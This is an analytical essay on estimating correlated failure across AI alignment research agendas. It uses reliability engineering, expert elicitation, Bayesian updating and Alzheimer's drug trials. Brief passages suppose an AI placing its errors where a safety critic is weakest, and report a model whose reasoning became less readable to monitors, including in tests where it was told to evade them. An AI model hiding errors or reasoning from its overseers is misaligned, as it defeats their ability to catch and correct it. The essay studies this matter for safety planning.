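1. The pair fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so A must fail and B must be imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still work on many of the demands that defeat A. Since nobody knows how many, assume that it works on none of them. This can only make the estimate too pessimistic.
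3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about the whole channel and has no bearing on which demand comes next. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A fails on this demand.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Step 3 doesn't work for two channels that are both certain to have faults, because the assessor would also need to know whether the same inputs are hard for both, which is very difficult to measure.

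Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, illustrate the argument with two urns. One contains all the demands the system could face, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other contains all the programs that B's development process could have produced, with a black ball for each flawed program. Drawing from one urn doesn't affect the other, so the draws are independent for someone who knows how many black balls each contains. But an assessor who doesn't know may take a black ball from the first urn as evidence that the whole problem is difficult, and so that the second urn contains more black balls too.

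Littlewood and Rushby argue that there is only one sound reason for the assessor to link the channels in this way, namely the possibility of a fault common to both. If A fails in a test, for example, the engineers may have misunderstood the requirements for the whole system. The assessor therefore sets aside a probability C for such faults and assumes that if there is one, A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

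C + (1 − C) × P(A) × P(B)

where P(A) is now the assessor's probability that A fails, and P(B) that B is imperfect, if there is no common fault.

This has the same form as q + (1 − q)fⁿ, with C in place of q, but the numbers are very different. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a well-designed system could justify values of 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) for C, 10⁻³ for P(A) and 10⁻² for P(B).

| | Two-channel protection system | Three agendas of the running example |
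|---|---|---|
| Failure through something shared | 0.00001 | 0.3 |
| Failure through separate causes | 0.00001 | 0.045 |
| Total | 0.00002 | 0.345 |
| Part due to what is shared | One half | 87 per cent |

The research premise is 30,000 times as likely to be false as the protection system is to have a common fault. Engineers can justify such a low probability of a common fault because the two channels share little equipment, and the requirements they share are a few basic safety properties that specialists have examined at length. Engineers also know what a working shutdown system looks like, whereas nobody has yet supervised an AI system far more capable than people.

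Littlewood and Rushby recommend a shortcut that is accurate only when C is small. They let assessors drop the factor 1 − C and use each channel's overall failure probability, which gives C + P(A) × P(B). This barely changes the result for the protection system. For two agendas that share the premise of the running example, it gives 0.3 + 0.58², or 0.636, which is more than each agenda's own 0.58 probability of failure.

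### Claim limits

British assessors often reject any claim of a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, however good the evidence. The recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as an admission that some doubt about the most basic assumptions will always remain. They think assessors could plausibly justify a C as low as 10⁻⁷, but choose 10⁻⁵ so that it also covers any other link between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels.

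With such a limit, improving the channels soon has little effect on the total. If P(A) and P(B) both fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this may be a reason to be sceptical of claims of extreme reliability, or that their method may be too crude for such systems because it combines real common faults and uncertainty about dependence in one number.

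An incident they describe supports the sceptical interpretation. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and whichever was judged healthier sent the commands. The one in charge was producing correct commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. The designers' mistake about how to judge a computer's health therefore disabled both the main system and its backup. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

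An assessor of research agendas can borrow the idea of a claim limit, but not the number. Suppose three agendas share no known premise and each fails with probability 0.4. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.064. If the assessor reserves 0.05 for a fatal premise that nobody has listed, the probability rises to 0.111, and even with ten such agendas it can't fall below 0.05. The 0.05 is invented, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the list of premises is complete.

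### Why a premise is not a second channel

Littlewood and Rushby rule out multiplying by q as if it were p_B, even though a premise, like the perfection of channel B, is either true or false. Their argument works only for a property that guarantees the channel won't fail, belongs to the channel as a whole, and is uncertain in a way that no evidence can reduce. They reject "has a valid proof of correctness" as a substitute for perfection because a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong in a way people could discover.

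A research premise fails the same requirement, because evidence can reduce the uncertainty about it. A true premise also does not guarantee that the agenda will succeed. The uncertainty about a finished program is arguably reducible too, because an inspector might find the fault. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this difficulty by treating p_B as a frequency among all the programs that the development process could have produced, so that inspections and proofs change only the assessor's estimate of it. Their approach does not carry over to a premise, because a premise does not belong to such a population.

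The requirement matters because step 3 of the argument works only if A's failure is no evidence about B once the two probabilities are known. If an agenda that depends on the premise fails, the assessor's credence that the premise is false should rise from 0.3 to 0.52. Multiplying by 0.3 would ignore this evidence. A premise that both agendas need therefore belongs in C.

The product bound could still be useful for finished techniques. Suppose the critic misses one serious error in 100, and another agenda produces a method for proving programs safe that has a 0.1 probability of being unsound. If the two have nothing else in common, the probability that a serious error gets past both is at most 0.001. But if an AI system deliberately puts its errors where the critic is weakest, p_A could approach 1, which would raise the bound to 0.1. The assessor would also have to add a term C for the possibility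 that both techniques check for the wrong thing.

Such an argument may not need a perfect channel. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to a "quasi-perfect" channel, with a failure probability below some tiny limit ε. If a reactor calls on its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives 99 per cent confidence that the channel will never fail in that time. This adds a term to the bound, ε(1 − p_B), for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel. Similarly, if a premise has to hold for only 99 per cent of tasks, the calculation must still account for the other 1 per cent.

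### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Setting aside a probability C works only if the assessor believes that it covers all the dependence between the channels. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) sought results for assessors who can state beliefs about each channel but can't say how those beliefs are connected. For each channel, the assessor gives a claim and a doubt. For example, someone who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ makes a claim of 10⁻⁵ with a doubt of 0.05.

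Write a and b for the two claims and α and β′ for the corresponding doubts, with the channels labelled so that α is no larger than β′. (This β′ has nothing to do with the beta factor.) The assessor's probability that the system fails is then at most

ab(1 − β′) + aβ′ + (1 − a)α

In Littlewood and Povyakalo's first example, the assessor is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻². The product of these claims is one in ten million, but the bound is about 0.05. This is because both claims could be wrong in the same circumstances, and in the worst case A would then always fail and B would certainly be imperfect. That case has a probability of 0.05, so the claimed values barely affect the bound.

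The paper's second example miscalculates the bound. An assessor is 99 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻³ and 99.9 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻¹. The paper gives a bound of about 0.0011, but its formula gives about 0.0020. That is twice the smaller doubt, 0.001, which weakens the paper's rule of thumb that the bound roughly equals the smaller doubt.

An assessor who knows a little more can get a much lower bound. Suppose that in the first example they are also certain that p_A is at most 10⁻³ and p_B is at most 10⁻¹. The formula for this case reduces the bound from 0.05 to about 0.000005, although the paper prints twice that. If they know instead that the standard deviation of their beliefs about each probability is less than four times its mean, the system's failure probability is less than 25 times the product of the means. The original bound is so high because the assessor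 had not ruled out total failure, and nobody could honestly rule that out for a research premise they think has a 0.3 chance of being false.

Littlewood and Povyakalo also show that an assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each claim can be at least 90 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below the product of the claims, in this case 10⁻⁷. Littlewood and Rushby describe the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". This result looks far more favourable than the bound of 0.05, but it doesn't contradict it, because it doesn't limit the failure probability in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, where the system could be certain to fail.

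The same gap can mislead a research funder. In the running example, an assessor could truthfully report 70 per cent confidence that the chance of all three agendas failing is only 0.064. A funder deciding whether to rely on the portfolio needs the overall chance of 0.345, which also accounts for the other 30 per cent.

Littlewood and Povyakalo point out that the average failure probability per demand is not enough to calculate the chance of surviving many demands. If a technique's failure probability per task is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the average is 0.1. Using that average gives a 0.35 probability of completing ten tasks without a failure. The correct figure is about 0.51, because if the lower rate is the true one, it applies to all ten tasks. Uncertainty about a shared rate makes it more likely both that everything fails together and that everything succeeds.

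## Setting and revising credences in a shared premise

These calculations assumed values for q, the credence that the shared premise is false, and f, the probability that an agenda fails for reasons specific to it. An engineer would get the equivalent numbers from pooled failure records, but nobody has such records for a claim like "judging an AI's work is easier than doing it".

Engineers are not much better off with rare accidents, though. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on responding to warnings of catastrophe, discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned of the danger, but they had no large statistical trials to rely on. The essay concludes that their case differs from AI only in degree, because risk analysts often have to extract imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements. It adds that there is no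 alternative when someone has to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good answer to an assessor reluctant to give a number for q, but the quality of that number depends on the questions asked and the experts who answer them.

### Asking experts for a credence

Getting probabilities from experts is called elicitation. Littlewood and Rushby leave it aside because the details depend on the system in question, but structured methods have a common outline, designed to make the answers depend less on who speaks first or most confidently. For the running example, the procedure might be:

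1. The assessor words the premise so that people could later agree on whether it was true, for example by stating for what share of tasks judging has to be easier than doing.
2. Each expert reads the same summary of the evidence and gives a probability in private, with reasons.
3. The experts discuss the reasons, and each then revises the probability, again in private.
4. The assessor combines the final answers, usually by averaging them, and reports the range as well.

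The experts should give q and f separately, because anyone asked only whether an agenda will fail may mix the two. The overall probability of failure is still a useful check. If an expert says 0.3 for q, 0.4 for f and 0.4 for overall failure, the answers conflict, since the first two imply 0.58. Her 0.4 for f may include the possibility that the premise is false, in which case the correct f is about 0.14.

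Experts also differ in how well they judge probabilities. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on questions from their field whose answers the assessor knows, and gives more weight to those who do well. This method is hard to apply to a premise about future AI. An assessor could test experts on how often today's critics find planted errors, but those who predict this well may be no better than others at predicting how unbuilt systems will behave.

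Sometimes an expert can defend only a partial answer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, handle this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below some target. The analyst then considers every full set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one least favourable to the system. The equivalent for a premise is to ask the expert for a range of q and plan for the upper end.

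The people who know an agenda best often work on it and want it to succeed. In *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on calculating the risk of catastrophes, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the desired answer instead of the correct one. They suggest splitting an assessment between a "blue" team that tries to be objective and a "red" team that argues for danger, with each team repeatedly criticizing the other's work. In assessing a shared premise, the red team would argue that it is false.

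### Experts who make the same mistake

Averaging cancels out experts' errors only to the extent that the errors differ. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n equally good estimates is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent experts, and no number of them can be worth more than two. The limit arises in the same way as the one that a common cause sets on redundant components.

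Experts trained in the same field have usually read the same textbooks and rely on the same experiments. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years. A poll of biologists during that time would probably have found nearly all of them in agreement, but asking a hundred of them would have provided almost no more evidence than asking one.

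The same problem arises when several opinions rest on the same piece of evidence. Suppose ten researchers say that judging is probably easier than doing, and all of them base this on one experiment, whose result was twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. An assessor who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1 in favour of the premise. If the assessor treated the ten opinions as separate evidence, they would multiply the odds by two ten times and arrive at 1,024 to 1.

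The assessor should therefore ask what each opinion is based on, and count the separate pieces of evidence rather than the number of experts who agree. It also helps to consult people from outside the field, such as auditors, examiners and referees of mathematical papers, who have seen how often a confident judge misses a serious error. They know less about AI, so their individual estimates may be worse, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the AI researchers.

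### Adapting a beta-factor checklist

Engineers who lack failure records can estimate a beta factor from a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508 covers, for example, whether the two channels' cables run separately, whether the channels use different technology and whether different people maintain them. Each answer is worth points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor, which for sensors lies between 1 and 10 per cent.

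This conversion would be no use for research agendas. In the running example β is 0.52, far above the top of the scale, and it would change if the teams became more competent, even if the premise stayed the same. The points are also given for measures such as keeping channels apart, which makes it less likely that one fire or one careless technician disables both, but keeping research teams apart does not make their premise any more likely to be true.

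The idea of a fixed list of questions is still worth borrowing, because it makes assessors look at the same things in every portfolio. The list could include these questions. Has anyone tested the premise directly? Did the tests cover the range where the agenda needs the premise to hold, or must assessors extrapolate from weak systems to much stronger ones? Have competent critics tried to refute it? Would its supporters have abandoned it if the tests had gone the other way?

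To turn the answers into a credence, someone would have to score the premises of many past research programmes using only what people knew at the time, then count how many premises with each score proved false. They would still have to decide which past programmes resemble AI alignment. Without such a study, the answers can only help experts give their own probabilities, and adding up points would make those probabilities look better founded than they are.

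### An allowance for premises that nobody listed

Even a careful elicitation covers only the premises that someone thought to ask about. Nuclear risk analysts call the resulting doubt completeness uncertainty. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* that it includes both factors analysts know they have left out and factors they have not recognised. An assessor can write down the known omissions, such as a decision not to consider whether governments might ban a technique, but can only reserve some credence for the unrecognised ones.

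Ord and colleagues explain why such a reserve is necessary. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it has really calculated the probability *if its argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. They suspect that the chance of a flaw is higher than one in a thousand. According to a statistical model they cite, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

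They apply this to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Some people feared that its collisions might create a kind of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential safety analysis compared the collisions with those that cosmic rays cause in space, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake.

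The case for the accelerator's safety relied on a premise that nobody had listed. The accelerator had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers will always find that their planet has survived, however dangerous particle collisions are. Their corrected calculation still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. But many capable physicists had missed the gap, even though the Earth's survival was at stake.

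An argument can be flawed in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculation. An assessor of research agendas can make all three kinds of mistake. Here the theory consists of ideas about how AI systems learn, and the model includes the table of agendas and premises. Even specialists make calculation errors, as when Littlewood and Povyakalo printed a bound at about half its correct value.

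The allowance matters most when the calculated risk is low. Let u be the credence that every agenda needs some unlisted premise that is false. A u of 0.05 raised the probability of total failure by about 73 per cent for the three agendas with no known premise in common, but raises it by only about 10 per cent in the running example, from 0.345 to 0.378. An assessor therefore has more reason to worry about u when they believe a portfolio is diverse than when they already know its agendas share a premise.

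There is little evidence about how large u should be. The hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied had listed the types of only 13 of 22 reported incidents. If assessors of AI research missed premises at that rate, a credence of 0.3 that a listed premise is false would go with roughly another 0.2 for unlisted ones. Missed antibiotic doses are not much like false premises, so this suggests only that setting u at 0.01 would be overconfident. An assessor could get a better figure by taking research programmes that failed for known reasons, reading what supporters and critics wrote at the start, and counting how often anyone had named the premise that caused the failure.

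Unknown facts could also help, since researchers might find that an agenda doesn't need one of its premises. Ord and colleagues accept the general point that doubt about an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. So someone who calculates a 0.99 probability that every agenda will fail should lower that estimate.

A second, independent argument also reduces the allowance. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for using several independent arguments. Physicists expect any tiny black holes it made to evaporate. If that is wrong, they have a separate reason to think no such black hole could behave in the way a disaster would require. If both are wrong, the long lives of certain dense stars, which cosmic rays also strike, show that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Supporters of a research premise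 can do the same by finding evidence for it that would hold even if their main argument failed.

### Revising the credence after a failure or a success

After an agenda has failed, Bayes' theorem shows how far to revise q. The calculation is easiest with odds. In the running example, a credence of 0.3 that the premise is false is the same as odds of 3 to 7. An agenda is certain to fail if the premise is false and fails with probability 0.4 if it is true, so a failure is 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as likely in the first case. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds by 2.5. After the first they are 7.5 to 7, a credence of 0.52. In general, after k failures and no successes,

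P(premise false) = q / (q + (1 − q)fᵏ)

where the denominator is the familiar probability that k agendas all fail.

| Agendas that have failed | Credence that the premise is false | Probability that the next agenda fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Someone who treated the agendas as independent would still give the fourth a 0.58 probability of failure after watching the first three fail.

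One success proves that the premise is true, however many agendas failed before, because no agenda can succeed if the premise is false. The next agenda's probability of failure then drops to 0.4. This holds only if the successful agenda needed the premise and a false premise guarantees failure. If a false premise merely raises each agenda's failure probability to 0.8, one success lowers q from 0.3 to about 0.13, and one failure raises it to 0.46 instead of 0.52.

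How much a failure should raise q also depends on f. If agendas of this kind fail with probability 0.8 even when the premise is true, three failures raise q only to 0.46. If they fail with probability 0.1, a single failure raises it to 0.81. After a failure, supporters of the premise can argue for a high f by saying that the agenda was badly run and would have failed anyway, while critics can argue for a low f by saying that it had every advantage. The assessor should therefore get everyone to state f before the results come in.

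An assessor who knows why an agenda failed should use that information instead of the average. If the lead researchers leave before testing anything, the failure is equally likely whether the premise is true or false, so q stays at 0.3. A well-run experiment in which people judge no better with the critic's help than without it would be stronger evidence against the premise than the failure alone.

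Many agendas have not yet succeeded but never officially fail. Suppose a quarter of the agendas that would eventually succeed if the premise were true would have done so by now. The probability of no success so far is then 0.85 if the premise is true and 1 if it is false, so one agenda's lack of success raises q only from 0.3 to 0.34.

With so few results, the starting credence still matters a great deal. After three failures, an assessor who began with a credence of 0.1 that the premise is false will have reached 0.63, and one who began at 0.6 will have reached 0.96.

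### What failed components teach

If we know for certain that a generator fails on 0.28 per cent of demands, independently each time, three failures in a row don't change the probability that it will fail on the next demand. In practice, an engineer who saw three failures in a row would rightly stop believing the 0.28 per cent figure.

When the failure rate is unknown, one component's failure changes what people should expect of the next, just as it does with research agendas. Imagine a batch of pumps with a 0.3 probability that the factory left a seal out of every one. Without the seal no pump works, and with it each pump fails with probability 0.4. The engineer's credence that the seals are missing rises to 0.52 after the first failure, 0.73 after the second and 0.87 after the third. Her advantage over someone judging research agendas is that she can look up how often the factory has left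 out seals in the past, open a pump to check, or order from another factory.

Salako and Zhao study a harder case, in which the assessor doubts that the trials are independent and doesn't know the failure rate. A self-driving car, for example, may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. They find that a system that runs without failing sometimes deserves less confidence than one that has failed a few times. A plausible explanation is that an unbroken run may be one long stretch of easy conditions, whereas a few isolated failures suggest that the trials differed. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may become less confident as successful tests accumulate, at least when using their cautious method.

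A long series of successes on similar, easy tasks is weak support for a research premise. If an agenda needs critics to help people judge very long programs, success with a thousand short programs should count as closer to one favourable result than to a thousand.

### Alzheimer's drugs and the amyloid hypothesis

A run of failures that share a premise can be hard to interpret, as the search for Alzheimer's drugs shows. In people with the disease, a protein called amyloid-β builds up in the brain. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up drives the disease, so drugs that remove the protein or prevent it from forming should slow patients' decline.

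Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, reviewed the Alzheimer's trials on a U.S. government register from 2002 to 2012. The 413 trials covered 244 compounds. Regulators approved one, memantine, which treats symptoms. No drug intended to change the course of the disease had beaten a placebo on its main measures, although a few were still in trials. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, a sceptical review from 2026, presents the overall success rate of 0.4 per cent as that of disease-modifying drugs, but their success rate in that period was zero, because memantine isn't one.

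Amyloid was the most common target, accounting for 70 of the 146 disease-modifying compounds. Cummings and colleagues also state that 145 of 221 disease-modifying trials, about two thirds, targeted amyloid. But their table gives 145 as the number of trials of all disease-modifying small molecules, so the two-thirds figure may be an error.

The next failures looked more damaging. BACE inhibitors block an enzyme that helps make amyloid-β, and *BACE-1 and γ-Secretase as Therapeutic Targets for Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2019 review, treats the enzyme as one of two main drug targets. Between 2017 and 2019, companies stopped trials of several of these drugs, and in some trials patients on the drug did slightly worse on cognitive tests than patients on a placebo. *Alternatives to amyloid for Alzheimer's disease therapies* (2020), a report on a November 2019 symposium, says it was becoming more apparent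 that the field needed other targets. By 2021, according to *Nanomedicine-based technologies and novel biomarkers*, more and more people were suggesting that researchers abandon the amyloid hypothesis.

Then, in 2022 and 2023, large trials of two drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, reported positive results. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug declined 27 per cent more slowly over 18 months than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Even the sceptical review accepts that both drugs modestly slow decline in carefully selected early-stage patients, though it stresses that neither stops or reverses the disease.

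The earlier failures were weaker evidence against the hypothesis than their number suggests, partly because most drugs fail anyway. Cummings and colleagues give a success rate of 19 per cent for cancer drugs. If an amyloid drug is no more likely than that to succeed, even if the hypothesis is true, each failure multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is false by at most about 1.23. Cummings and colleagues also count 13 compounds aimed at tau, another protein, and 62 meant to protect nerve cells in other ways, and these had done no better.

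The failed trials shared the timing of treatment as well as the hypothesis. Cummings and colleagues report suggestions that anti-amyloid drugs might work if doctors gave them earlier, before other damaging processes take over. Suppose an assessor had started with the credences in the middle column below, and assumed that a drug fails with probability 0.9 even if the hypothesis is true and treatment starts in time. The last column shows the assessor's credences after 20 failures, all in patients treated at the same stage.

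| Possibility | Credence at the start | Credence after 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The amyloid hypothesis is false | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| It is true, but the trials treat patients too late | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| It is true, and the trials treat patients in time | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The failures would have shown that the trials probably shared a fatal flaw, but not which one. Even a thousand more failures in similar patients could not have raised the credence that the hypothesis is false above 0.5, because late treatment would have explained them equally well. Only a trial that changed one premise and kept the other could separate the two explanations. Some of the BACE trials enrolled patients at an early stage, which is one reason their failure was stronger evidence against the hypothesis. But the enzyme acts on proteins other than amyloid's precursor, so blocking it may itself have caused harm.

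The later successes confirmed at most part of what people had meant by the amyloid hypothesis. If the benefit comes from removing amyloid, as seems likely, they refute the claim that removing it cannot help. They do not show that amyloid is the main cause of the disease, and the sceptical review points out that nobody has confirmed a link between the particular forms of amyloid that the drugs target and the benefit to individual patients. In the running example, a success settles the matter because the premise is either true or false. When a premise can be partly true, the assessor needs to decide beforehand how large an effect the agenda requires.

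### How a drug portfolio allowed for correlation

Lo, Ho and colleagues (2013), in *Parallel Discovery of Alzheimer Therapeutics*, modelled an imaginary fund that would pay for 49 Alzheimer's projects at once, and tried to allow in advance for hypotheses that the projects shared. Cohen (2014), in *A Cure for Alzheimer's Requires a Parallel Team Effort*, describes the study as a call to investigate several mechanisms simultaneously.

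Two of the researchers, one at the drug company Genentech and one at a university, separately rated how strongly each project's success would predict each of the others'. The team converted "low", "medium" and "high" into correlations of 10, 40 and 80 per cent, and averaged the two sets of ratings. Correlations guessed pair by pair can be inconsistent with one another, so the team then replaced them with the nearest consistent set.

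In the model, each project has a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and succeeds if the score is above a threshold. If each of the 49 projects has a 0.05 probability of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.92 when the scores are independent. It falls to about 0.54 if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.4, and to about 0.24 at 0.8.

This is far better than assuming independence, but it describes a shared difficulty, not a false premise, because every project keeps some chance of success. The team could have represented the possibility that the amyloid hypothesis is false by adding a probability that every amyloid project fails. Averaging the two experts' estimates also did not correct any mistake they shared, and both worked in a field that had relied on the same animal studies. Cummings and colleagues note that many anti-amyloid drugs had helped animals and then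 failed in people.

### Evidence about a premise before any agenda fails

Evidence can also bear on a premise directly. Several approaches to safety depend on people or other AI systems checking a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer, for signs of misbehaviour. All of these approaches need the chain of thought to remain informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's written reasoning was less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. OpenAI concludes that researchers need to develop ways of checking models beyond reading their chains of thought.

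The report is one company's account of one model. It rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's wider tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The report should still affect the prospects of every approach that reads the chain of thought, although none of them has yet failed. If the three agendas of the running example shared this premise instead, and such a report were twice as likely when the premise is false as when it is true, the credence that it is false would rise from 0.3 to 0.46, and the probability that all three fail would rise from 0.345 to 0.50.

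This premise depends partly on what developers decide, unlike the premise that judging is easier than doing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers put their names to a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy and extend its design until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

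An assessor should therefore ask whether developers can build highly capable models with readable reasoning, and whether they will. Machine learning specialists can help with the first question. The second depends on competition between companies and on any rules they agree to, so the credence in this premise could change without any new discovery about how AI systems work.

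## Choosing which agenda to fund next

Credences about a shared premise matter most when a funder must choose between agendas. Suppose the funder in the running example already supports the three agendas and now has money for a fourth. The probability that all three fail is 0.345. Some candidates for the fourth depend on the premise that judging an AI's work is easier than doing it, and others do not.

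### What a fourth agenda adds

A fourth agenda makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other three fail. It therefore lowers the probability that every agenda fails by

P(first three fail) × P(fourth succeeds, given that the first three fail)

A fourth agenda that depends on the same premise has a 42 per cent chance of success overall. But if the first three have failed, the credence that the premise is false rises to 0.87, and the fourth agenda's chance of success falls to 0.13 × 0.6, or 7.8 per cent. Funding it therefore lowers the probability of total failure by only 2.7 percentage points, from 0.345 to 0.318. An agenda independent of the premise and of the other three would lower it by the same amount with an overall chance of success of only 7.8 per cent, because its chance would not fall when the others failed.

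Some agendas might work only if the premise is false. For example, developers might divide a dangerous task among several AI systems, hoping that the systems would find it hard to conspire because none could tell whether another's part was sabotaged. If such an agenda succeeds 20 per cent of the time when the premise is false, its overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. Because the other three agendas are certain to fail when the premise is false, it lowers the probability of total failure by the full 6 points.

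| Fourth agenda | Chance of success overall | Chance of success if the other three fail | Reduction in the probability that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the same premise | 42% | 7.8% | 2.7 points |
| Independent, weak | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.7 points |
| Independent, stronger | 20% | 20% | 6.9 points |
| Works only if the premise is false | 6% | 17.4% | 6.0 points |

A funder who wants at least one success should therefore rank candidates by their chance of succeeding if the others fail. By that measure, an agenda with a 6 per cent overall chance of success is worth more than twice as much as one with a 42 per cent chance.

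The ranking also depends on what the funder already supports. The first agenda that relies on the premise lowers the probability of total failure by 42 points, the second by 17, the third by 6.7 and the fourth by 2.7. The agenda that works only if the premise is false lowers it by 6 points, however many premise-dependent agendas the funder already supports. If these were the only two kinds available, a funder with money for three agendas would do slightly better to choose three that rely on the premise, and add the other kind fourth.

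Few real alternatives are exact opposites, but some become more valuable when others fail. In a comment on *Uncorrelated Bets*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone from the charity Founders Pledge says its climate fund looks for such pairs. The fund supports both cutting emissions faster and removing carbon dioxide from the air, which will matter more if the cuts fall short.

### Choosing a backup as if the first choice had failed

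Economists have studied the same problem in college applications. Ali and Shorrer (2025), in *Hedging When Applying*, consider an applicant whose chances at different colleges are correlated, for instance because all of them will look at the same exam result. In their example the exam score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

| College | Value to the applicant | Score needed | Chance of admission | Value × chance |
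|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Match | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Safety | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.219 |

An applicant who can apply to only one college should choose the match. With two applications, the best pair is the reach and the safety, without the match. The second college matters only if the reach rejects her, which means her score is below 0.78. That lowers her chance at the match from 0.5 to 0.36, but her chance at the safety only from 0.875 to 0.84. As a backup, the safety is therefore worth 0.21 and the match 0.16.

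Ali and Shorrer note that the options could also be research projects of different difficulty, when the researcher can follow through with only one. For a research funder, the equivalent of a safety college is an agenda that needs only a weaker version of the shared premise. If the critic agenda requires judging to be easier than doing for 99 per cent of tasks, a good backup might achieve less but require this for only 80 per cent.

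People often neglect correlation when choosing among risky options. *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching* (Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants earned money for good application strategies. When admissions were correlated, participants made worse choices, aiming too high and leaving out attractive safety options. Research funders may not make the same mistake, but they get far too little practice with correlated bets to learn from experience.

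A funder could instead pay for one agenda at a time and wait to see whether it fails. This saves money if an early agenda succeeds. But if the funder needs only one success, waiting improves the odds only if the funder learns why an agenda failed. Learning only that it failed doesn't improve the choice of the next one, because a funder who planned well would have already chosen that agenda on the assumption that the earlier ones failed. Waiting is more useful in Ali and Shorrer's model, where someone who succeeds at an easy project can go on to a harder and more valuable one. In that case, three attempts in sequence are worth as much as seven at once.

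### Testing the premise before funding

A direct test of the premise could provide that information before the funder pays for any agenda. Suppose the funder can afford three agendas, chosen from the original three and three alternatives. Each alternative has a 20 per cent chance of success, independent of everything else. Without a test, the best choice is two of the originals and one alternative. The probability that all three fail is then 0.412 × 0.8, or 0.330.

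Now suppose the funder can have a free test that is always right. If the premise is true, the funder chooses the three original agendas, which all fail with probability 0.064. If it is false, the funder chooses the three alternatives, which all fail with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. The overall probability of total failure is

0.7 × 0.064 + 0.3 × 0.512 ≈ 0.198

Funding all six agendas without a test would lower it slightly further, to 0.177, but would cost twice as much.

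Real tests cost money, take time and can be wrong. The table shows the effect of adding each of these limitations, assuming the funder makes the best use of the test result.

| Plan | Probability that every agenda fails |
|---|---|
| No test, three original agendas | 0.345 |
| No test, two originals and one alternative | 0.330 |
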